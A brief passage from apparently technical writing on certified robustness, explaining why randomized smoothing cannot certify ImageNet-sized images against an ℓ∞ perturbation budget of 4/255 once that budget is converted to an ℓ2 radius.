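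The conversion gets worse as images get larger. At 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation of length 6.1. With s = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is 3.8. It therefore cannot certify any ImageNet photograph at that budget, however many members the ensemble has.
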